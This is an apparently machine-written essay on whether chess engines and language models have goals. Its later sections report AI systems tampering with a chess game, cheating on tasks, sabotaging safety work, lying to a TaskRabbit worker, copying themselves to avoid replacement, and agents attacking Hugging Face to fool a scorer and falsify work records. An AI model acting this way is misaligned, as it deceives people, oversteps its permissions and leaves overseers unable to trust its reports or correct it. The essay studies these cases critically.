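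|---|---|---|---|
| Any legal position | Best legal move | Best legal move | Best legal move |
| The opponent takes a queen illegally | Cheat back if it helps | Play on from the new position | Ask whether to carry on |
| The opponent looks nervous | Unsettle her further | Play on | Play on unless she wants to stop |
| Someone reaches for the off switch | Block the way | Do nothing | Stop playing |

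When legal moves are the only means available, the best way to win by any means is to play the best legal move. Three programs with these goals would therefore play the same way and earn the same rewards. Their rewards would stay equal over any number of games, so more training wouldn't help distinguish them.

Researchers could tell two such goals apart in the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, because the agent could detect a coin anywhere in the level. They can't show a chess engine an off switch, because it has no way to detect one. Giving it a camera and training it to interpret the images would produce a different system. So it may be a mistake to assume that the engine has one of the three goals and we just haven't found out which.

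If we have to choose, the middle column is the best description. The post points out that any part of a network that dealt with the outside world would be wasted, because it wouldn't help find good moves. A network with either of the other two goals would need to represent opponents and switches, and nothing in its training would have rewarded it for doing so.

### Harmless because it has no goals, or because it can do so little?

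The post responded to *The Problem*, a 2025 text in which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. MIRI uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish play less hard, and if she spoils its plan, it immediately finds another. MIRI says that this behaviour doesn't require human-like desires or emotions.

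A MIRI staff member who had worked on the text replied to the post that chess engines do pursue goals, and that they are safe because they can do so little. If a system has few possible outputs, people can list them all and check whether any is dangerous. AlphaZero's network chose among 4,672 possible chess moves, counting every kind of move from every square, and a person could check them all. A system that writes text can't be checked this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of 100 tokens.

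The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess might become very good at it and still show no desire to win in anything else it did or wrote, because its training would not have rewarded that. Neither side offered an experiment to test this prediction.

Another reason the number of outputs is a poor guide to safety is that a narrow system's effects depend partly on what people have connected it to. A program that can only answer "yes" or "no" is harmless if it sorts emails, but could be catastrophic if a "yes" launched missiles. The phone model in Togo produced one number per person, and that number helped decide who got money.

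Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". MIRI uses it to mean a behavioural goal within the system's domain. The post's author calls a system goal-oriented only if a simple description of its goal explains what it does. The author thinks "trying to win" doesn't explain what a chess engine does outside chess, because the engine ignores many actions there that would help it win. But an engine that can't reach its off switch has no chance to guard it, so its failure to do so isn't evidence that it lacks the goal of winning. Its good chess moves also aren't evidence that it would guard the switch if it could.

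Another participant in the discussion explained that MIRI was arguing that a superintelligent system would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not predicting that Stockfish itself would become dangerous. Stockfish does show that a system can adapt its plans over a long series of moves without wanting anything in the human sense, and the MIRI staff member said the example was mainly meant to answer people who think this is impossible. The example provides no evidence about which goal a system with a much larger domain would have.

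### Ngo's six traits

The table below uses Richard Ngo's six traits of goal-directedness to make a more detailed comparison. Entries that begin with his name paraphrase his remarks, and the others apply his definitions to cases he didn't score.

| Trait | Calculator | Route planner | Search-based chess engine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Ngo: probably none | Ngo: slight at most | None | High |
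| Planning: considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | Ngo: probably none | Ngo: slight at most | High, but only for chess moves | Ngo: able to, but doesn't always |
| Consequentialism: chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Ngo: probably none | Ngo: limited, since it reroutes people around traffic | High | Ngo: partial, since people also follow rules |
| Scale: takes account of effects that are far away or a long time off | Ngo: probably none | Ngo: slight at most | Very low, since nothing counts beyond the current game | Ngo: for some people, the whole world and several centuries |
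| Coherence: works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Ngo: probably none | Ngo: slight at most | High | Ngo: imperfect, since people have inner conflicts and change their goals |
| Flexibility: adapts its plans when circumstances change | Ngo: probably none | Ngo: slight at most | High within a game, none outside it | High |

The engine scores higher than the person on consequentialism and coherence, because she might turn down a winning trick she finds unsporting, or play badly because part of her wants to go home. She scores much higher on self-awareness and scale. Ngo treats each trait as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that the list is complete. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because an engine and an absent-minded person could get the same total and still behave completely differently.

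A high score on some traits also doesn't justify predictions that depend on other traits. To resist being switched off, for example, a system would need to understand that it can be switched off and that its actions can affect whether this happens. The engine's excellent planning doesn't give it either kind of understanding.

### Would a chess robot resist being switched off?

Someone who is winning a game of chess doesn't want to be pulled away from the board, and people may expect the same of a machine. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

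Omohundro argues that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it always does whatever best serves that goal, it will give a very low value to letting someone turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. The argument doesn't depend on a fear of death. The same reasoning gives the robot grounds to obtain more computing power, improve its own program and prevent anyone from changing its goal. These are instrumental sub-goals, which an agent pursues because they help it to achieve something else. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complains that critics call this reasoning anthropomorphic, although it applies equally to companies and bacteria. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends a general version, arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar sub-goals across a wide range of final goals.

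Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of winning its current game when its operator walks towards the off switch. If its only goal is to win, and it can predict that its chance will fall to zero if she reaches the switch but stay at 90 per cent if it blocks her, it will block her. A chess engine in the same position doesn't make this calculation. It compares perhaps thirty legal moves, and their scores don't depend on whether anyone is near the switch.

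Omohundro's definition seems to exclude the chess engine. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. He also says that almost every sufficiently powerful system will develop these drives as it learns and improves itself. But a system can set out to improve itself only if it can foresee what changing its own code would do, and a chess engine can't.

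The robot's behavior also depends on exactly what its goal is. Omohundro notes that if the goal were to maximize its internal count of games won, the robot could simply raise the number and never play. If the goal were only to win the current game, the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

#### Broersen's objection

Jan Broersen of Utrecht University makes a more basic objection in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project. He thinks a chess program's goals really belong to its programmers, but his main point doesn't depend on this. He argues that programmers define a program's goal relative to a search space, the set of possibilities the program looks through. The goal means nothing outside that space, so no amount of extra computing power could make the program pursue it there. Broersen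 says it begs the question to reply that a program might have a larger search space. His example is that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

Broersen is right about computing power, since a faster engine only looks further ahead in the same game. But a search space can be larger than its designers realise. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy described a program that played Nintendo games by trying sequences of button presses. It was bad at Tetris, in which falling blocks pile up until the player loses. Just before it lost, it paused the game and left it paused. Most people wouldn't call pausing a way of playing Tetris, but it was one of the moves available to the program. The program could only press the game's buttons, so it had no way to stop Murphy from unplugging the console.

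Anyone who uses Omohundro's chess robot as a warning about ordinary chess programs can fairly be accused of assuming what they need to prove. The accusation is less fair to Omohundro's own claim, which is conditional and concerns a system that can already act in the world. His choice of chess as the example may have contributed to the confusion.

#### Survival and a cup of coffee

Hinton's argument that an intelligent agent will need to survive to achieve its goals is a version of Omohundro's. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. She said that if you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She added that nobody expects Sora, an OpenAI program that generates videos, to worry about being shut off before it finishes one.

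The coffee example shows that sub-goals can be modest, not that they never arise. Someone fetching coffee will walk round a puddle and take enough money to pay. They stop there because they have other aims and little depends on one cup of coffee. Hinton needs only modest sub-goals like these to conclude that an agent will give some weight to its own survival, but he would need much more to conclude that it will fight its operators. Ngo likewise thinks that instrumental sub-goals make an agent dangerous only if its goals are large enough in scale to benefit from those sub-goals and it pursues the sub-goals even to extremes.

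Sora is a weak counterexample, because Hinton was talking about agents that can create sub-goals, and generating a video on request doesn't require sub-goals. But it does show that his argument leaves out many AI systems, including chess engines and programs that rank embryos.

Mitchell made these remarks in April 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, later said that the AI agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to them. Her account is better evidence for instrumental sub-goals than any thought experiment about chess, but it concerns general-purpose agents that could write and run their own code.

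### Would it get tired of chess?

A person who had to play the same opening forty times in a row would probably get bored, and a brilliant player might get bored sooner than a beginner. This doesn't necessarily mean that a machine clever enough to beat everyone would eventually lose interest.

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because it ties up abilities a person could use for something else. If they are right, boredom is useful to someone who has other things to do. A chess engine has nothing else to do, and nothing like boredom builds up in it from one game to the next. With the same settings and computing time, it should play as well in its millionth game as in its first.

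AlphaGo resigned one game in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It did so because DeepMind had set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below a certain level, and with a different setting it would have played on.

An engine's persistence can also mislead people. MIRI describes Stockfish as persisting single-mindedly and gives it as an example of not losing motivation. If a woman studies one chess position for twelve hours, we can infer that it matters a lot to her, because she has resisted the wish to eat, sleep and see her friends. Stockfish hasn't had to resist anything, so its persistence doesn't show how much it cares, though it does help to predict its next move.

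A machine could have something that worked like tiredness. Di Paolo's overheating robot, for example, would sometimes have a reason to put off its work, but we could predict this from its cooling system, not its intelligence. Most narrow systems are more likely to have trouble because their inputs change than because they have run for a long time. A program that ranks embryos might do worse as soon as a clinic replaced the cameras in its incubators.

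### Can it play well without wanting to win?

In 1989, after two top grandmasters had lost to chess programs, Thierry Paunin asked Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in an interview whether a computer would ever hold the title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. He said that a machine would always be a machine and that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination.

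*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes this interview alongside what Kasparov wrote seven years later. In February 1996 he played a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, which sacrificed a pawn in the first game. Kasparov called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought no computer would play it, because computers couldn't see the long-term effects of damaging an opponent's pawn structure. He lost that game but won the match, then lost a non-title rematch to an improved Deep Blue in 1997.

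A program can find such a sacrifice without any sense of pawn structure. Suppose giving up a pawn loses one point now, but the weaknesses it creates win back two points eight moves later. A program that searches four moves ahead scores the sacrifice at minus one and rejects it, while one that searches ten moves ahead scores it at plus one and may play it. Both programs use the same procedure, but the second one's move can look inspired to a human opponent.

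Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with an evaluation function that had about 8,000 features, according to its builders' paper, so its way of evaluating positions was more complex than the "fairly simple" one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Modern engines play better when they combine search with a neural network that judges positions without looking ahead. Kasparov was therefore right that something like intuition helps, but wrong to think that a machine couldn't have it or couldn't make up for lacking it.

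Kasparov was also right about some of Deep Blue's weaknesses. After losing the first game in 1996, he tried to give the computer nothing concrete to aim at, such as a piece to win or a king to attack, because it would then play without a plan. He won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. But he had learned this from watching Deep Blue play, which is a much better basis for predictions than the general idea that a machine is only a machine.

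Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue also had no passion for chess. A promising young player who lost her passion might never become a grandmaster, because she needs it to get through years of study and to concentrate in the fifth hour of a game. Deep Blue didn't need passion for either, because its makers supplied its chess knowledge and a computer keeps calculating without encouragement. Someone who concludes from its lack of passion that it must play badly is thinking of it as a human player who has lost hers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard Kasparov's mistake as a kind of anthropomorphism too.

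A system's lack of human motives doesn't show that it is good at its task. iDAScore has no preference about whether a patient has a child, but a clinic can't use that fact to predict how many pregnancies to expect. Researchers had to compare iDAScore with embryologists in a trial to find that out.

### Why people make these inferences

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a flap that opens and closes. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one wrote almost entirely about shapes and movements. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, and many wrote that the large triangle was bullying the other two.

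*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later research has extended this finding, and that simple patterns of motion are enough to give an impression of goals. According to *Selfhood-attribution in a social context*, people even ascribe intentions to automatic doors. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* notes that people who attribute goals to an unfamiliar thing can treat it as rational and predictable. This works well for predicting a chess engine's moves, which may encourage people to predict in the same way how the engine would respond to being switched off.

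*The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 article, cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents, even when they admit that the agents have none. The effect was most robust for systems that use language and respond to what the user does, so it may be weaker for a chess engine than for a chatbot.

People do the same with systems that are still learning. In an experiment reported in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), participants watched reinforcement learning agents and said what they thought the agents were learning. Their answers fell into four themes: the agent's goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning. They tended to see the agent as actively weighing options, much as a person would, instead of just reacting. According to the paper, people may project onto an agent a task goal that differs from its actual one.

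*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which fifty participants considered a case where a user gives an AI system a harmless goal and the system chooses harmful means, which lead to financial losses. On average, participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 and the user's at 38.1, and they blamed the AI more. This may have been reasonable, since in this case the AI had chosen the means independently. The same answer would be less reasonable for a program that ranks embryos, because it doesn't choose any means.

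However, people don't treat machines exactly like other people. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) examines whether people take an AI's ironic remarks as deliberate. As the title indicates, they do so only partially.

#### Misleading names

Programmers can encourage these inferences by the names they choose. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized labels such as "GOAL". One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early AI program whose name had caused a good deal of needless excitement. By the 1970s people thought of it as a rather stupid program for solving puzzles. McDermott suggested that it should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". People would probably have been slower to attribute human traits such as boredom to a program with that name.

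The dull names McDermott recommends can make a program sound less capable than it is. Someone told only that Deep Blue was a "move searcher" might have made the same prediction as Kasparov.

#### Two opposite mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares reject both anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism, even in arguments for conclusions they accept. They think AI could well wipe out humanity, but not because it would resent working without pay. People who make that argument are assuming that an intelligent machine would have human emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that an AI would carry on with its task until everyone was dead, without knowing that people had wanted something else. A system good enough at predicting the world would know what its operators had meant, and the danger is that it might not care.

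In their view, the film *The Matrix* combines the two errors. Its machines are cold and logical, as people expect machines to be, yet they feel disgust at human irrationality.

It is sensible to predict what an AI system will do by looking at how people made it and how it behaves. But this approach doesn't by itself support the expectation that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to people. That expectation needs separate arguments about training, which can't be drawn from the example of a chess engine.

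Knowing how a narrow system works often predicts its behavior better than a description of its goal. In Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, the engineering professor Cindy Grimm imagines a manager who orders a robot that can see apples and pick them up. The developers give it a camera that detects roughly circular patches of red pixels and a gripper that moves to wherever the patch is. One day the robot reaches for a picture of a hot air balloon on someone's shirt and tries to drive the gripper through the person wearing it. This would astonish the manager, who knows only that the robot sees apples, but not someone who knew it was detecting red pixels.

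## When the system is a general-purpose language model

Unlike a robot that reaches for red pixels, a language model can interpret an instruction to leave people alone, and almost any other instruction, because its domain includes whatever people write about. It can represent opponents, operators, off switches and itself, and a user can give it a new goal in one sentence. If developers let it run commands on a computer, it can also affect things its user never had in mind.

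### Told to win at chess

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes did this without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

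A chess engine can't cheat in this way. Its programmers built the rules into the list of moves it considers, so an illegal move never gets a score. A language model has only read about the rules and may break them. We can therefore distinguish "win by any means" from "pick the best legal move" in a language model, though the two look the same in an engine.

The tampering fits "win by any means" better, but it doesn't show that the models were determined to win. Someone given the same instruction at a chess club would assume that the rules applied, but at a hacking contest they might not. The models may have treated their access to the computer as a sign that anything was allowed. Explicitly asking the models to play by the rules would help separate these explanations.

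### Where the goal could come from

One possible source of a language model's goals is next-token training. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", a model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

When a language model writes an answer, there is no correct next token for it to predict, because the text doesn't exist until the model has written it. This is a problem for the view, held by some people, that predicting the next token is all a model ever aims at. Knowing this supposed goal is also little help in working out what the model will write. A model trained only to predict the next token will continue a landlord's letter by demanding the rent and a tenant's reply by asking for more time, and nothing suggests that it wants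 either.

Developers then train the model towards a character, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say is usually a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict that word, but it will often steer the joke towards a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear. When reinforcement learning rewards a whole answer, an early word can gain value from what it leads to, as the door to the treasure did. By Butlin's standard, this kind of training can give a system a goal, which next-token training could not.

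The third possible source is an instruction in the prompt. A goal given this way doesn't change the model's weights, which may be in use in thousands of other conversations with other goals. It disappears when the conversation ends unless some software stores it. In this way it resembles the friends' goal of getting wool in their board game, which mattered to them for one evening. But the friends took up that goal because they wanted to play, while a model takes up the goal in a prompt largely because developers trained it to follow instructions.

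The table shows what each source might contribute when a user tells a model to win at chess, and how one could check.

| Source | Possible contribution | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | Knowledge of chess, and of how fair players and cheats behave | Give a model with only this training the opening of a story about each kind of player |
| Training towards a character | Readiness to do what users ask, and perhaps reluctance to cheat | Give the same instruction to copies with different later training |
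| Instruction | The goal of winning this game | Change "win" to "lose" and leave everything else alone |

The grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B is a mixed case because the instruction specified the goal square, but the model's tendency to pursue useless keys probably came from training.

### One model, many conversations

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question through interpretationism, the view, close to Dennett's, that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that each conversation is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that we shouldn't look for a single set of desires belonging to the whole model. For example, a model might try to beat one user at chess while letting a nervous child win in another conversation. The model as a whole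 then seems to want contradictory things, although the desires within each conversation are consistent.

Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He credits these entities with "quasi-desires", a term that lets him describe what they steer towards without settling whether they really want it.

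An interpretationist works out what the agent in a conversation wants by comparing explanations of what it writes. Suppose the agent explains how to remove a stain with bleach but refuses to explain how to poison someone with bleach. A desire to help without doing harm explains both responses, while a desire to predict the next token explains neither. Now suppose a user asks the agent to play a pirate who hates her. She could take the pirate's threats at face value, or she could suppose that the agent is still trying to please her by playing a pirate well. The second explanation is better if the agent drops the accent and tells her to call an ambulance when she writes that she has chest pains.

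This account implies that there are a huge number of agents, most of which last only a few minutes. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires and doesn't require them to be conscious, which makes this result less absurd than it would be if desires required a rich inner life. A more serious worry is whether a model behaves consistently enough for desires to explain what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions for having internal representations, but they are much more tentative about whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

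Other philosophers take stronger positions on both sides. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They criticise sceptics who infer that it can't think because it is "just" a certain kind of mechanism. That inference is too quick, since a description of someone's neurons doesn't rule out that she wants children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that give words a literal meaning. If they are right, a model that outputs "I want to help you" isn't reporting a desire. But its actions could still show what it steers towards, as a missile's do.

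### Stated preferences and effort

If a model had stable preferences across conversations, it would make more sense to credit the model itself with goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by repeatedly asking language models to choose between two outcomes. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a formula that allows for inconsistent answers:

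probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A has an average utility of 2, B has 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose A half the time.

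Larger models gave more coherent answers and less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably nobody had meant to teach it. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also found that larger models' answers to open questions increasingly matched their fitted utilities.

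Coherent answers are weaker evidence of values than they may seem. Because the method forces a choice, an even split could mean that the model finds two outcomes equally good or that it has no settled view. The woman deciding between two countries would consider these very different. The larger problem is that choosing an outcome in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, so the choice may not match behavior. For example, a man who says he would rather end poverty than own a boat may still spend every weekend on his boat.

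*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports an experiment on whether such preferences affect how well a model works. The experiment needed tasks on which effort made a visible difference. Telling models to try harder didn't raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the researchers used persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, and their choices again showed coherent preferences. Each model then entered a pretend competition in which the prize was an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own preferences. In one case, a sponsor would pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay about bike lanes won.

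Three AI judges compared the essays without knowing about the prizes, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts. No model reliably did better work on any of the four tasks for an outcome it had said it preferred, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 human lives. The models could have done better, since telling them to use the greatest care improved their work on all four tasks. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved the essays and grant abstracts. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words. When they told the models to try harder, 88.1 per cent of these features moved in the direction the judges favoured. When they offered a preferred prize, 52.5 per cent did, about what chance would produce.

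The researchers conclude that paired choices don't reveal desires that motivate behaviour as human desires do. This seems right about the preferences they tested. But a person paid to write about bike lanes might write equally well for any sponsor, and the researchers had no human results for comparison. One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the models' written reasoning rarely showed this suspicion, and that harmful prizes in the same prompts did affect the models' work.

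The models wrote worse when winning would fund something like a weapon aimed at an ethnic group. The researchers attribute this to training against harm. That is plausible, but a preference that comes from training can still be a preference. An employee who did careless work for a cause she found repulsive would be showing what she cared about, even if her parents had taught her to feel that way. So the experiment is evidence against one kind of goal in these models and some evidence for another.

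### A narrow lesson with broad effects

*Chess bots do not have goals* predicted that training a language model on chess need not make it want to win at anything else, because the training would reward only chess. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a different narrow task that had much broader effects.

"Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs" describes an experiment in which researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to requests for help with code by supplying code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, including praise for dictators and suggestions that AI should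 enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

The comparison groups are the most informative part of the study. Copies trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did copies trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So flawed code alone can't explain the change. The change seems to have depended partly on what the examples implied about the assistant, since an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code probably has other bad traits too.

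Later experiments support this explanation. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting answers were misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of activation inside the models that is associated with morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model's answers worse, and weakening it made a misaligned model's answers better, so the pattern helps to cause the bad behaviour. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the misalignment.

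The effect can also appear without deliberately bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as by sabotaging work on AI safety. When the developers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the bad behavior in other situations largely disappeared.

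Training a chess engine on bad moves would only make it play bad chess. A language model has learned about many kinds of people, and training it on a narrow task can change which kind it resembles. This weakens the reasoning behind the prediction about chess, because training didn't reward the model for praising dictators either. The prediction may still be right, since playing chess well isn't a sign that a player is sinister. The changed model also gave acceptable answers to most questions, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it had acquired the goal of enslaving people.

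### The TaskRabbit story

People often take stories about language models as proof that the models have goals of their own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has repeatedly told one about GPT-4. GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that keeps out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

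Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person for this kind of task and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the website on its behalf. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 leaves out these prompts and interventions, and Harari's version closely follows that account.

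The prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of hiring someone and a false identity, but not the lie about poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine, the model's training data contains many complaints about captchas from people with impaired vision, which made the excuse statistically likely. That explains why GPT-4 picked this excuse, but not why it gave one at all. OpenAI reports that when the researchers prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make something up.

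Smith and colleagues offer a useful scale for such cases. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and she would act differently if she expected something else. Placing GPT-4 on this scale would take more than one conversation. One would have to vary what the worker says, for example by having him say that he likes working for robots, and see whether GPT-4 still claims to be a person.

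In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it, and he concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. But Quanta Magazine found that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the experiment, had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. The chatbot was then shown a made-up company email which said that its replacement would abandon this goal and indicated how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic document, and he defended his conclusion with his argument about sub-goals.

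Even the shutdown in such experiments may exist only in the text. *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* points out that typing "I need to shut you down" into a chat window doesn't shut anything down. To do that, the user would have to clear the conversation or stop the program on the server. A model that objects to the sentence is responding to text, perhaps as a character in a story would. Smith and colleagues likewise think it is unclear whether a model that follows a prompt to play a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone.

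In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One team thought a chimpanzee called Nim was signing sentences, until it studied the videos and found he was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields were too ready to find human traits, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. They call for proper hypotheses and control conditions.

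Their criticism applies well to Harari's and Hinton's stories, but less well to the work of Betley and colleagues, who had comparison groups and measured rates. It also doesn't show that a system whose goal came from a prompt is safe. Mitchell, who is generally sceptical of these stories, told Quanta Magazine that models with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

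### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. Researchers had not scripted the attack. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone, but mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examines why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on messages and written reasoning that OpenAI supplied.

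The agents' instructions do not seem to explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had received hacking tasks, but none involved Hugging Face, and METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. An agent passed by producing a piece of data meant to prove it had broken into its target. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce this data without a break-in, so they had little need for stolen answers. They didn't use the data because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

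As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents were therefore like the man who searches his coat for keys he left at the office. Since what would have worked can't by itself explain what they did, one has to suppose that they were aiming at a passing score and had a false belief about how to get it.

This comes close to Turner's test for whether a system pursues reward, since the agents tried to get the score without doing the task. But many of them had no chance of doing the task, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have chosen the score over the task. Some agents also worked together on legitimate solutions, although they weren't supposed to cooperate.

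A wish to pass doesn't explain everything either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. Other agents recruited them, sometimes pressing them hard, and argued that an agent whose own attempt was already spoiled had nothing to lose. Having nothing to lose doesn't explain why an agent would choose to help. METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

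These conclusions rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why the agents acted as they did. There was so much of it that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. Training that rewarded high scores, or helpfulness towards anyone who asks, might have contributed.

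Even so, the incident is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model merely does what its prompt says. On that view, an agent with an impossible task should try for a while and then report failure. The incident is much less surprising if the agents would do a great deal to get a passing score and would help others do the same. They need not have hated Hugging Face or feared being switched off. METR also found that when agents planned to falsify the records of their work, the reasoning it saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people.

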